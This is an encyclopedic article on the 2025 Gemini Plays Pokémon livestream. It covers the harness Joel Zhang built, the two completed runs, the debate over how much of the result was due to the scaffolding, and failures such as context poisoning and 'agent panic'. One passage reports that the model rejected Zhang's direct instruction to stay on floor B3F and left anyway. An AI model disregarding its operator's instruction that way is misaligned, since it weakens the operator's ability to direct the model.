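# Gemini Plays Pokémon: the 2025 livestream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue

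## The stream and its two completed runs

Gemini Plays Pokémon is a Twitch livestream in which Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro played the 1996 Game Boy game Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built and ran the stream. The model finished the game on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours, and finished it again in June after 406.5 hours. Zhang kept changing the software around the model during the first playthrough and held it fixed for the second. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly celebrated the first completion. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the most detailed account of both playthroughs.

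### How a language model plays a game

A large language model is a program that, after training on a vast amount of text, produces new text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts images as well as text, and it generates reasoning before it answers, a stage Google calls thinking.

A model's context is everything it can take into account when it produces its next output. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a context of about a million tokens, which PhoneArena put at hundreds of thousands of words. The limit matters in a long game because playing does not change the model. Its only record of the last hour of play is the text about that hour still in its context. Several weeks of screenshots, reasoning and button presses will not fit, so something outside the model has to determine what to keep.

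A language model also cannot press a button. The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software that deals with both problems. It feeds the model information, stores its memory, offers it tools and carries out its actions. Zhang connected his harness to an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy on an ordinary computer. The harness took a screenshot, read facts such as the player's position from the game's memory, sent both to the model, turned the reply into button presses, waited for the game to update and began again. In the counts below, an action is one model output that sends a sequence of button presses to the game. A run is one playthrough from a new game.

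*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a forum post from April 2025, mentions a small neural network that had already beaten Pokémon Red that February. Its makers had trained it on the game by reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for progress, and had tailored some of the rewards to particular places on the map. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a general-purpose model that people also used for writing code and analyzing long documents, and the stream was interesting as a test of how far such a model could get.

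### What finishing Pokémon Blue requires

The player is a young trainer who travels through a region called Kanto, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses a party of them in turn-based battles. Eight of the opposing trainers are gym leaders, who each give the player a badge when defeated. A player with all eight badges can cross a cave called Victory Road and challenge the Elite Four, a group of strong trainers who fight one after another. The Champion is the next opponent, and beating the Champion puts the player in the Hall of Fame and ends the main story. Catching all 151 kinds of Pokémon is optional.

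The player can rarely walk straight from one badge to the next. Small trees and water block some paths, and getting past them requires Hidden Moves, such as Cut and Surf, which a Pokémon can use outside battle. Getting each move involves several tasks. For Cut, the player has to complete a quest aboard a ship, catch a Pokémon that can learn the move, put that Pokémon in the party and teach it. For Flash, which lights up dark caves, the player has to catch ten kinds of Pokémon and then walk back to find the assistant who gives it out. Surf and Strength both depend on the Safari Zone, a park of four maps that costs 500 units of the game's money to enter and where each visit ends after 500 steps. A player who gets lost there has to pay again, and one who fails too often can in effect be stuck for good.

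Buildings work in much the same way. In the Rocket Hideout, the base of a criminal gang, the elevator works only with a Lift Key that a gang member drops on the fourth basement floor, and some floors are mazes of spinner tiles that carry the player in a set direction. Silph Co., an eleven-floor office tower, has doors that open only with a Card Key. The seventh gym stays locked until the player finds a Secret Key in a mansion full of switches. Victory Road adds boulder puzzles similar to the warehouse game Sokoban, in which the player has to work out the whole sequence of pushes beforehand. Battles wear the party down throughout, and if every Pokémon in it faints, the player loses half their money and returns to a Pokémon Center.

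Few of these tasks are hard for a person. The difficulty for a model is more in how they depend on each other, since an errand that takes hundreds of actions may only open a door on the way to something else.

### Zhang's project

On the stream's About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang introduced himself as a 30-year-old software engineer with no tie to Google. The idea came from Claude Plays Pokémon, a stream on which David Hershey, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, had its model Claude play Pokémon Red. Zhang picked Blue because Claude was already playing Red and because Blue was the first Pokémon game he had played. The choice makes little difference to the task because the two versions are nearly identical, apart from a few Pokémon that appear in only one of them. Zhang thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and was curious how much of the game Gemini would manage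 with better tools.

It is less clear who paid for the model's use. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports no sign that Google was giving Zhang credits, but also passes on secondhand claims from viewers that the company had emailed him and might have helped with credits or usage limits. Zhang later shared the design of his set-up with Google, which thanked him for it and described him as independent.

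Run 1 began on 28 March 2025 with an experimental version of the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp 03-25. It was a development run, so Zhang could change the harness when the model had trouble and then continue the same game. He broadcast this work along with the play. The model became Champion on 2 May. The run's recorded time was 813 hours out of the 840 in those 35 days, so the game was running nearly round the clock.

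Zhang wanted to make no such changes during the second run. He launched it on 17 May, but five days later Anthropic's stream restarted with the new Claude 4, and Zhang reset his own game because viewers asked to watch the two models side by side. Run 2 is the playthrough that began on 22 May, using Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 and a harness with minor improvements. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system left the model hopelessly stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and restart the run from the beginning. He also asked viewers not to treat the pairing with Claude as a serious competition.

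### Half the time, a third of the actions

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 28 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Finished | 2 May 2025 | June 2025 |
| Model version | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp 03-25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 |
| Harness | changed during play | fixed |
| Hours | 813 | 406.5 |
| Actions | about 106,500 | 36,801 |
| Average time per action | about 27 seconds | about 40 seconds |

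Playing time halved while the number of actions fell by roughly two thirds, so each action took longer on average. The cause is not clear from the totals. The newer version may have generated more reasoning before each answer, or the finished harness may have called additional instances of the model more often. Google charted progress mainly in hours because models differ in the time they take per action. It also cautioned that other Pokémon projects define an action differently.

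The action count for run 1 is also somewhat too low. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports, citing Zhang, that the stream's timer and action counter were both inactive for about the first 48 hours. Zhang corrected the timer but left the counter alone because it was unclear how many actions were missing. If the model acted at its average pace during those two days, about 6,700 actions are missing and the true total is about 113,000. This would change the drop in actions between the runs only slightly, from 65 to 67 per cent.

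It is much harder to tell what caused the improvement, because both the model version and the harness changed between the runs. The second run used the finished harness from the start, while the first began with a less complete one. Separating the two effects would take at least a run of the older version in the finished harness. Google did compare different Gemini models in the same harness and found that the choice of model had a strong effect, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failing to find even fairly simple paths. This is good evidence that the model matters, but it does not measure the gain between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released within weeks of each other.

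Run 2 also used a different prompt, which instructed the model to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it had learned about the game in training. According to Google, this probably prevented some errors but may have deprived the model of useful knowledge in a few places. The model also took a different route to the next town in run 2, going through the Seafoam Islands, an optional five-floor cave that may be the hardest in the game. In that respect, the halved time slightly understates the gain.

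Luck also makes it hard to judge progress between the two runs. The model needed 17 attempts to get what it required from the Safari Zone in run 1 and five in run 2, but one of the run 1 attempts failed only because the player's bag was full. With one playthrough on each side, it is impossible to say how much of the difference would appear again in a repeat. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* suggests that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, and estimates that these might take a year, by which time there would be new models to test.

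Both runs were slow by human standards. A person needs about 26 hours to finish the main story, according to a figure from the website How Long to Beat cited in PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*. Run 1 took about 31 times as long, and run 2 almost 16 times. These ratios exaggerate the difference in skill, since a person does not wait half a minute between short bursts of button presses. But the runs were also long when measured in actions, of which they took tens of thousands.

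### How Google used the result

Google staff were promoting the stream well before Gemini finished the game. On 18 April, Logan Kilpatrick, product lead for Google's AI Studio, a service for developers, announced on X that Gemini had won its fifth badge. His chart tracked the model from its first battle to that badge, about 500 hours in. He wrote that the next best model had only three badges, "though with a different agent harness". That model was Claude, and the difference matters because the two harnesses gave their models different information and tools.

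Pichai shared the post the next day and left out the qualification. "We are working on API, Artificial Pokémon Intelligence", he wrote, in a post that Benzinga reproduced. The joke plays on artificial general intelligence, the field's name for a system with the full range of human abilities, and on API, the usual abbreviation for the interface through which one program calls another. He posted again when the model finished the game on 2 May. DeepakNess' *Gemini 2.5 Pro plays Pokemon* quotes the post: "What a finish!", followed by the news and thanks to Zhang for creating and running the livestream. The post did not mention that the harness had changed during play. The press did mention help. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* described it as "some light developer intervention", and The Decoder as "significant technical support".

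Pichai repeated the joke on stage at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, on 20 May. PhoneArena reported that he cited all eight badges and said Google was now closer to Artificial Pokémon Intelligence, to laughter and applause. The live blog of Outlook Business (2025) also recorded the remark. It does not appear in Pichai's *Google I/O 2025* (2025), the version of the speech on Google's site, but that text is an edited transcript. When he spoke, the second attempt was three days old and Zhang was about to abandon it, so Pichai was describing only run 1.

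Google published the technical report on 17 June. In the introduction, it cited Gemini Plays Pokémon, a hobbyist's stream, as an example of the complex agentic systems that the new models made possible, in which a model acts through tools over many steps. Google disclosed more in the report's section on the stream than Pichai had in his posts. It explained that Zhang had modified the set-up during run 1 "as difficulties arose", called only run 2 fully autonomous, and described at some length where the model had struggled.

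## What the harness did, and whether it was too much help

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a good deal of help finishing Pokémon Blue. Zhang's harness gave the model a text map of everywhere it had been, stored a record of its progress, and let it call on other instances of Gemini that Zhang had prompted for particular jobs. He added some of these parts after watching the model get stuck. How much credit the model deserves depends on what each part did, which is easiest to see by following one turn in the final version.

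### One turn of play

A turn was one pass through the harness's loop and ended in one action. The harness first captured the screen and drew a grid over it to help the model judge positions. It also read part of the game state from RAM, including the player's position, the party's condition and details of the current map. Google says this subset of the game's memory should be enough to play the game.

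The map was probably the most important text the model received. It was a fog-of-war map, which left out every tile the player had not yet seen. The harness wrote it in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. For each explored tile, the harness recorded the coordinates, the type (such as ground, grass, water, spinner or a tree that Cut can remove) and the number of visits. It also marked exits to other maps. Viewers could see a picture of this map above the game, but according to *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, the model received only the text version.

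Besides the map, the context included the player's items and party and a list of goals. The list had three main goals in order of priority, followed by entries for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition. The model set these goals and could change them at any time. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before everything else, told the model to beat the game and to explore, explained how the text version of the screen worked, and gave a few general tips.

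The map helped the model follow the instruction to explore, since the model could find new places by heading for the edge of what it had already seen. There is some evidence that it relied on this. When the stream continued after run 1, the model got lost in Mt. Moon, a cave it had crossed weeks earlier. One viewer suggested that the completed map was now a handicap because it had no blank areas left to draw the model towards the exit.

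With all this in its context, the model either chose the buttons itself or called a specialist instance. The harness put delays between the presses it sent to the emulator, which once made the game harder. On a sloping route called Cycling Road, the player landed on a tile where walking off required faster button presses than the harness allowed.

### Summaries and a critic

The record of play grew with every turn, so the harness had to keep shortening it. About every 100 turns, Gemini summarized the recent messages and the summary replaced them. Every 1,000 turns, the harness compressed the summaries further. Over run 2, this comes to roughly 370 summaries and 37 rounds of compression. Zhang said he shortened the record to reduce the number of tokens he had to send to the model.

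The map bypassed this process. Ordinary code stored it, so a tile recorded on the first day was as accurate as one recorded in the last hour. The model's knowledge of where things were was therefore much more reliable than its knowledge of what had happened, which depended on what its summaries had kept.

Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini, called Guidance Gemini, read the same context as the main model and criticized its play, partly to catch hallucinations. It also suggested what to do next under the heading "Walkthrough", which made some viewers wonder whether Zhang was supplying a published game guide. He explained that the advice came only from Gemini's training and was often wrong or incomplete. He had considered using an external walkthrough early on but ruled it out to keep things fair.

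It is not clear how much Guidance Gemini helped. It was the same model with a different prompt, so it was prone to the same false beliefs about the game, and Google lists Guidance Gemini among the causes of the main model's fixations. It also fits awkwardly with the run 2 prompt, because the walkthrough came from the knowledge of the game that the prompt told the model to disregard.

### Two specialists that reasoned in text

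The main model could call two specialists, the pathfinder and the boulder puzzle strategist. Both were instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro with narrower prompts.

Finding a route across a known map is an old and easy problem for a computer. One standard method is breadth-first search, which lists every tile one step from the start, then every tile two steps away, and so on until it reaches the destination. A short program can do this almost instantly without miscounting. For the pathfinder, Zhang prompted Gemini to simulate a search method in its own reasoning instead of running such a program, and to check the resulting path against the map. The prompt gave breadth-first search as an example but left the choice of method to Gemini.

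Finding a path this way is hard because one mistake about a wall can make the rest of the path useless. Google reported that the pathfinder often had to reason over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and that it found paths of up to 50 actions, or 150 in extreme cases. It found routes through the long maze of Route 13 and through the Safari Zone within the step limit.

Zhang added the boulder puzzle strategist late in run 1, when the model had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road by itself but was making slow progress on the third and fourth. The strategist's prompt described how boulders move, what the puzzle required, how to check a solution and how to write it out, but it did not contain the solutions. With this prompt, Gemini solved some of the complex puzzles on the first attempt. According to Zhang, the main model could occasionally succeed without the strategist,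 but the strategist made success more reliable.

According to Google, Gemini wrote most of the text of both specialist prompts, and Google thought it plausible that the model could create its own tools. But Zhang decided that a specialist was necessary and what it should do. As one forum commenter objected, Gemini had written what the developer asked for, and had not designed or tested the system.

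### The spinner maze on floor B3F

A specialist most clearly made a difference on the third basement floor (B3F) of the Rocket Hideout. The player needs to reach a staircase to the south. The staircase and an item in the same direction both look close on the map, but the only way to either is a long detour across a floor covered with spinner tiles. The map gave only the direction of each spinner, so the model had to work out where the player would end up.

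Google calls this kind of layout a "topological trap". The goal acts as an attractor because it seems to be nearby, but the correct route begins by leading away from it. A model that chooses a few button presses at a time can repeat the same mistake on every turn. Moving south looks like progress, the spinners or walls block the way, and on the next turn the staircase still looks close. The start of the correct route looks like a mistake until most of the route is complete.

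The main model did not get through the maze on B3F. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* recounts that Zhang eventually told it directly to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but the model rejected the instruction and left. The instruction was evidently not enough, since the model still had no workable route and had apparently concluded that the way forward was elsewhere.

On 14 April, Zhang added the pathfinder, and it solved the maze. Google's report describes it as able to do this in one attempt. Breadth-first search illustrates why the change helped. It would first list every place the player can reach in one step, and if a step lands on a spinner, it would list the place where the slide ends. It would then repeat this from each new place, recording where the player came from. Once the staircase appears on the list, following these records backwards gives the route. This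 procedure doesn't favor going south, so the apparent closeness of the staircase doesn't affect the result.

The main model and the pathfinder were both Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model could have solved B3F all along if asked for the whole route at once, in a context that was not too long. It did not recognize that it needed to approach the problem this way, but Zhang did. Readers who want to know whether the model can solve a maze will count this as a success for Gemini, but those who want to know whether it can get itself out of trouble will probably give Zhang more of the credit.

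Google found the same pattern in two other places. The only way through Route 13 is a narrow upper passage. On the third floor of Victory Road, the player has to push a boulder from the upper right to a switch in the upper left, and ignore the boulders, ladders and exits to the south.

### What happened without images, and with a weaker model

During one portion of the game, Zhang removed all images from the model's context and left the text. The model played roughly as well as before, and Google concluded that most of the model's performance did not depend significantly on the visual input.

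Zhang had Gemini 2.5 Pro play mostly from text, mainly because the model struggled to use the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen and picked up only occasional cues from them. Other models had the same difficulty. *Research Notes*, a hobbyist's account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, reports: "Model Vision of Pokémon Red is Bad. Really Bad." Without a refined harness, models from all three companies had a hard time leaving the bedroom where the game begins. In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, named understanding what the pixels mean as the first challenge for a language model.

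The test without images was informal. Google gives no figures for it and does not say which part of the game it covered, and seeing the screen may matter more in some parts than in others. But a large effect would have been hard to miss, and the result is consistent with what Google and outside testers observed about the models' vision. Keeping the images and removing the map would have shown more about how much the harness contributed.

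The second piece of evidence is Google's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same harness, using one run of Pro and two of Flash. All three started with Charmander, so the Pro run was separate from Runs 1 and 2, which both started with Squirtle. Google plotted the time each took to reach ten milestones, from the first battle to the second badge, on a scale of about 70 hours. Measuring in hours gave Flash some allowance for its speed, because each of its actions took much less time, although it needed more of them. A cross marked where a run ended before its next milestone, so the time shown there is only a minimum.

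Flash had the same map, goals and specialists as Pro but did much worse and could not handle long routes, which is strong evidence that the harness was not playing the game by itself. An independent tester using a different harness saw similar problems. Flash often failed to carry out a correct plan, and it once described a character as directly below the player and then moved up to talk to them.

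The comparison has limits. Three runs are few for a game in which luck matters, and the second badge comes well before B3F, the Safari Zone or Victory Road. If the harness simply swapped one model for the other, Flash also supplied the specialists in its own runs, so the weaker model had weaker helpers too. The comparison shows that the harness needed a capable model, but not that the model could have done without the harness, because Google did not compare runs with and without it.

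### The argument over cheating

Viewers were already asking Zhang in April whether his interventions were cheating. The strongest objection was about timing. He had added the pathfinder when the model could not get past B3F, and the boulder puzzle strategist when it slowed down in Victory Road. On this view, the result is partly his, because he noticed each failure, diagnosed it and supplied a fix. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* argues that changes during the run tainted the test, and that with too much scaffolding you are hardly testing the model at all. *On getting unstuck*, a later essay about Claude, gives "good scaffolding" all the credit, which is hard to reconcile with how badly Flash did.

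People also complained about the prompts. Google mentions only a few general tips, but a forum summary from the time of the first completion describes extensive work on the prompt, including a reminder to use Surf when a long route crosses water. This reminder helps the model avoid a particular mistake, though it does not reveal any locations or secrets. Zhang had not published the prompt, so readers could not check how many such reminders it contained.

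Zhang replied that his changes were meant to improve the model's general reasoning and decision-making, and that he had given it no walkthrough or directions for particular areas such as Mt. Moon. One edit discouraged the model from planning routes between floors, because he had noticed that this led to hallucinations. The only exception he admitted was telling the model that it had to talk to a defeated gang member a second time to get the Lift Key in the Rocket Hideout. He considered this requirement a bug, which the developers fixed in Pokémon Yellow.

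The instruction to stay on B3F looks like a second exception, because it named a particular floor and revealed that the solution was there. The model left anyway, so the instruction did not itself get the player through, but Zhang's list of specific help still seems slightly too short. He also pointed out that Claude Plays Pokémon had gone through similar refinement before it began streaming. That is a fair answer to anyone who singles out Gemini, but it doesn't show how either model would perform without an engineer.

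Zhang accepted that opinions could differ about the map. He argued that people build a mental map as they play, that current language models could not do this by themselves, and that the fog-of-war map made up for the difference. This is partly reasonable, since the map revealed nothing about places the player had not seen, and a person looking at the screen can usually tell water from grass. But the map was much better than a mental one. It never lost a tile or put a wall in the wrong place, and it recorded how many times the player had stood on each square, which few people could remember. It also spared the model the work of mapping, which is a large part of what makes the game's caves and mazes difficult.

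Some of Zhang's defenders thought the question was misplaced. They argued that developers at companies that deploy AI also notice where a model fails and add special handling, so a model in a carefully adjusted harness realistically reflects how people use AI. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) similarly read Google's account as an unusually candid look at the untidy work of getting an agent to function. *Research Notes*, which describes tests of Claude, also considered adding a "Navigation Claude" with an exploration map, but conceded that this was "a lot of spoon-feeding".

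This defense is right if the aim was to build a system that finishes Pokémon Blue. Zhang did that, and it hardly matters how much the model and the harness each contributed. The defense is less convincing if the result is supposed to measure the model, as Google's publicity suggested, though Zhang himself never claimed this.

### What the fixed harness settled

Run 2 answered the complaint about timing, at least in its simplest form, because nobody rescued the model when it got stuck. It also showed that the model could play from beginning to end with a single version of the harness. Run 1 had left that in doubt because Zhang kept changing the harness, and a later change might have broken something that an earlier part of the game depended on.

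Run 2 is still open to the complaint that Zhang had built its harness for the same game. The pathfinder existed because of B3F and the boulder puzzle strategist because of Victory Road, and in run 2 both were ready before the model reached those places. Machine-learning researchers try to avoid this problem by testing a system on material not used to develop it. Running the harness unchanged on a different game would have been a much better test of whether Zhang's improvements were as general as he believed.

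Run 2 included one such stretch, the Seafoam Islands. The model had bypassed these caves in run 1, so Zhang had not adjusted the harness in response to failures there. It had to push boulders through holes across five floors to block fast currents, and it got through with the existing tools. This suggests that the harness was more than a collection of patches for known obstacles. The evidence is limited, though, because the boulders follow much the same rules as those in Victory Road, and the strategist's prompt already explained those rules.

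The objection about perception also applies to run 2, which used the same text map and the same information from RAM. It is also still unclear how much each part of the harness contributed. Zhang did not repeat the game without Guidance Gemini, the specialists or the map, presumably because each playthrough took several hundred hours.

Later work has begun to test whether the human engineer is necessary. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the 2025 method as a human reading the record of play and rewriting the harness. They then gave that job to newer Gemini models. Each model started with the screen, the buttons and a text map of its immediate surroundings. At intervals, it reviewed its recent failures and edited its own prompt, tools and memory. In the early parts of Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald (2004), these edits closed most of the gap in button presses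 between the bare set-up and a hand-built harness.

The benefit again depended on the model. On Emerald, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached every milestone in the test at a median cost of $130 when it wrote its own harness. In the bare set-up, it reached 98 per cent of them for $215. The much weaker Flash-Lite reached 20 per cent in the bare set-up and no more than 13 per cent when it tried to improve its harness. These results are for later models, so they cannot show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done Zhang's part of the work in 2025. Even the bare set-up included a text map made from the game's memory, because the models still had trouble working out positions from the picture.

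## What the play showed about pursuing distant goals

Google credited Gemini 2.5 Pro with "remarkable long-term task coherence" because it kept working towards high-level goals despite setbacks, some real and some hallucinated. Researchers often call this long-horizon agency, the ability to keep choosing actions that serve a distant goal over thousands of steps and to recover from setbacks.

Pursuing a distant goal takes several abilities that do not always go together. A player has to stick to the goal, break it into smaller tasks, try again when one fails, and notice when the goal itself is mistaken. Gemini was much better at sticking to a goal than at dropping a bad one. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from people watching the stream rather than from measurement.

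### Errands, training and retries

The Hidden Moves are a good example of breaking a goal into steps, since Cut and Flash each took four. In run 1, the model finished the quest aboard the ship, identified Bellsprout as a Pokémon that could learn Cut, caught one and taught it the move. For Flash, it got the move from the assistant, caught a Pikachu in Viridian Forest and used a storage computer to swap it into the party.

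Each of these steps could take many actions. The harness kept the list of goals in the context on every turn, which helped the model remember what the steps were for. But the model still had to write the right goals and act on them for as long as they took. It is less clear that the model worked out the steps itself, since any published guide to the game lists them.

In a separate run that began with the Fire-type Charmander, the model lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses Water types. It correctly diagnosed the defeat, spent over 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against Water, by about 25 levels in total, and won the rematch. At the pace of the two completed runs, 24 hours is between 2,000 and 3,000 actions, during which the harness would have replaced the recent record with a summary 20 or 30 times. The model still did not lose track of what the training was for.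 The training was slow, at roughly an hour per level, so the episode is better evidence of patience than of efficiency.

The model entered the Safari Zone 17 times in run 1 and five times in run 2. Each failed visit probably made the next one easier, because the fog-of-war map kept every tile the model had reached. The 17 visits cost 8,500 units of the game's money, and the Safari Zone was one of the few places where repeated failure could have ended the run.

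The most impressive recovery was on Cycling Road, where the harness's delays between button presses left the model unable to walk off a tile. It tried an Escape Rope and the move Dig, which normally get a player out of a cave but do not work on Cycling Road. After four hours, it escaped by using Fly, which carries the player to any town they have already visited.

Google argued that because this trap cannot occur in the normal game, the solution cannot have come from the training data. The trap was new, but guides to the game explain what Fly does, and Pokémon has only a few ways to leave a place, so four hours is a long time to get through them. Still, the model kept trying different approaches and eventually used a familiar move for an unusual purpose, without help from Zhang or a guide.

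### The search for the Tea

The same persistence hurt Gemini when its goal was wrong. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants Tea, a special item that does not exist in the original game. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the Tea, and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

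This search was coherent in that the goal was stable and the model's actions served it. But failing to find the Tea did not make the model doubt that it existed. No single failed search could have ruled it out, since an item might always be somewhere the player has not looked. Still, a person would probably have begun to doubt it after an hour or two, and might have tried offering the guard something else.

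Google calls an especially bad form of this problem "context poisoning". False statements about the game get into several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summaries, and can take a very long time to remove. They probably persisted because the harness had the model read its goals and summaries on every turn, act on them, and then write the next summary from a record of those actions. An error in one summary was likely to reappear in the next, and correcting it in one place left copies elsewhere.

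As a result, the model would sometimes walk into a house and out again in case a guard had moved. It also let its whole party faint on purpose to get back to a Pokémon Center, instead of trying to walk out. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* considers context poisoning a bigger problem than the confusion between games that caused the Tea mistake. This seems right, because a prompt can warn a model about the remakes but cannot list every false conclusion it might reach during play.

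*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence of a related effect on a much simpler task. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. This separated execution from planning, because the researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge. They then edited the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and making the models larger did not solve the problem.

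Models that reason before they answer, as Gemini 2.5 Pro does, largely avoided the effect. The thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, and Sinha and colleagues noticed that their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Gemini was more vulnerable to context poisoning than the models in the experiment. They could ignore their old answers because everything they needed to redo the sum was still in the context, but once a summary had replaced Gemini's messages, that summary was often the only account of what had happened.

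### Long contexts and low health

Keeping the whole record would not have been a simple solution. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, about a tenth of what the model accepts, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal and does not explain the cause. It does distinguish between finding a fact in a long context, which the model did well, and using that context to work out what to do next.

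The benchmark results in the same report are consistent with this distinction. On LOFT, a retrieval test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.0 per cent with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and 69.8 per cent with a million. On MRCR-V2, which Google classes as a test of reasoning over long contexts, its score fell from 58.0 to 16.4 per cent. Neither test involves choosing actions in a game, so the scores do not measure repetition directly. But they suggest that Zhang's summaries, besides saving tokens, kept the model within the context lengths at which it reasoned best. However, a summary could leave out the detail that would have exposed a false belief.

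Google also reports what it calls "agent panic". When the party's health was low or its moves had few uses left, the model's reasoning repeatedly mentioned the need to heal or escape. Its play also seemed to get worse, and it stopped using the pathfinder for long stretches. This happened often enough that viewers in the Twitch chat recognized it. The name refers to the text the model produced, and Google writes only that the model simulated panic.

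Low health may not have caused the worse play, because a party is most likely to be weak deep inside a difficult cave, where the confusing layout and the long record of recent battles could also have caused it. Starting the model from the same spot with a healthy party and with a weak one would test this, but Google reports no such comparison. Whatever the cause, the model's tendency to escape slowed its progress, because a player who leaves a cave halfway usually has to cross it again. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* mentions that Zhang sometimes stepped in to limit the use of escape items.

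Similar failures have turned up in other harnesses. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026) describes "panic behavior" in Pokémon battles between language models. After a small tactical error, weaker models made further mistakes and lost games they could still have won. The paper cites Google's observation as an earlier example, though Google described something slightly different, Gemini forgetting a tool when health was low. The paper also reports corrupted memories, switching back and forth between goals, and excessive commitment to a plan, with different model families failing in different ways. Gemini's problems are therefore unlikely to have come only from the design of Zhang's harness.

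### Seven tries at the final battles

The end of run 2 shows that the model could succeed despite these weaknesses. According to a viewer's summary, it needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the Champion, with a smaller level advantage over its opponents than in run 1. After some of the defeats, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, even though it had already reached the Elite Four once and so could have used Fly to go straight back.

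The model also managed its supplies badly. It failed to buy suitable healing items, partly because it treated Full Heal, which only cures conditions such as poison and paralysis, as if it restored health. In one attempt, the Champion had only one Pokémon left, but the model lost because it did not revive its only strong party member. It had the items to do so and had used one shortly before.

Gemini made the mistake about Full Heal even though it could describe the item correctly when someone asked about it directly. It did not reliably apply what it knew during play, so a quiz about the game would have overestimated how well it could play. Karten and colleagues similarly note that models have read a great deal about Pokémon, but that recalling this knowledge is a different task from using it to make good decisions over many turns with part of the situation hidden.

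### What the model already knew about the game

Even so, the model's memory of the game was often useful. One follower of the Pokémon streams attributes some of the progress in run 1 to the model's having memorized that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree on the east side, which can be removed with Cut. Someone who did not know this might have searched the city for a long time. Guidance Gemini's suggestions and the idea of the Tea also came from the model's memory of the game.

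With the newcomer prompt for run 2, Zhang aimed to reduce the influence of the model's prior knowledge of the game's events, item locations and where each Pokémon appears. Zhang wanted to prevent hallucinations and to test more cleanly whether the model could reason its way through the game. Google judged that the prompt had at least partly worked, because the model avoided several of the confusions with other Pokémon games.

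We can't be sure how much the prompt achieved, because other things also changed between the runs. An instruction can't remove anything from a model's memory, so Gemini may have stopped mentioning what it remembered while still being guided by it, for instance when choosing which direction to explore. Run 2 was a somewhat cleaner test than run 1, but Gemini, unlike a child in 1996, already knew something about the game.

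### From a finished game to general agency

Finishing a game of this length does not show that a model can pursue long goals in general. A calculation by Sinha and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose a player gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ends the attempt. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *p*ᵗ, so the number of steps the player can complete with success rate *s* is ln *s* / ln *p*. At 99 per cent accuracy, the player has an even chance of completing only about 69 steps.

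Run 2 took 36,801 actions. To have an even chance of getting through that many without a mistake, Gemini would have needed an accuracy of about 99.998 per cent, or one mistake in 53,000 actions. It made mistakes far more often than this, but it finished because they were recoverable, which raises the question of how much of the recovery was its own doing.

Much of it was due to the design of Pokémon Blue, a forgiving game for children. A defeat costs money, but the player keeps their badges and the party keeps the levels it has gained, so even a failed attempt can make the next one easier. There is no limit on retries and no deadline. The goal never changes, and the badges show how far the player has come. Zhang was also patient, warning in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that weeks might pass in run 2 before he would consider the model truly stuck.

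Under these conditions, completion is much better evidence of persistence than of efficient planning. A player who wastes 20 hours looking for an item that does not exist can still reach the Hall of Fame. Many tasks outside games leave less room for error. An assistant that sends the wrong payment or deletes the wrong file may not get a second attempt.

Persistence still matters to some extent, because Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse with the same harness in the same forgiving game. But a test of planning has to measure more than whether the model finishes. Karten and colleagues timed newer models on the route to the first gym in Pokémon Emerald, using the same harness for each. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both completed the route, but Gemini took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The average human player needed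 1 hour 22 minutes.

Completion is also all-or-nothing, so a small improvement can determine whether a model finishes the game. Discussing Claude Plays Pokémon in Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, David Hershey said Claude might get slightly better at a few skills and beat the game, which would then no longer be an interesting benchmark.

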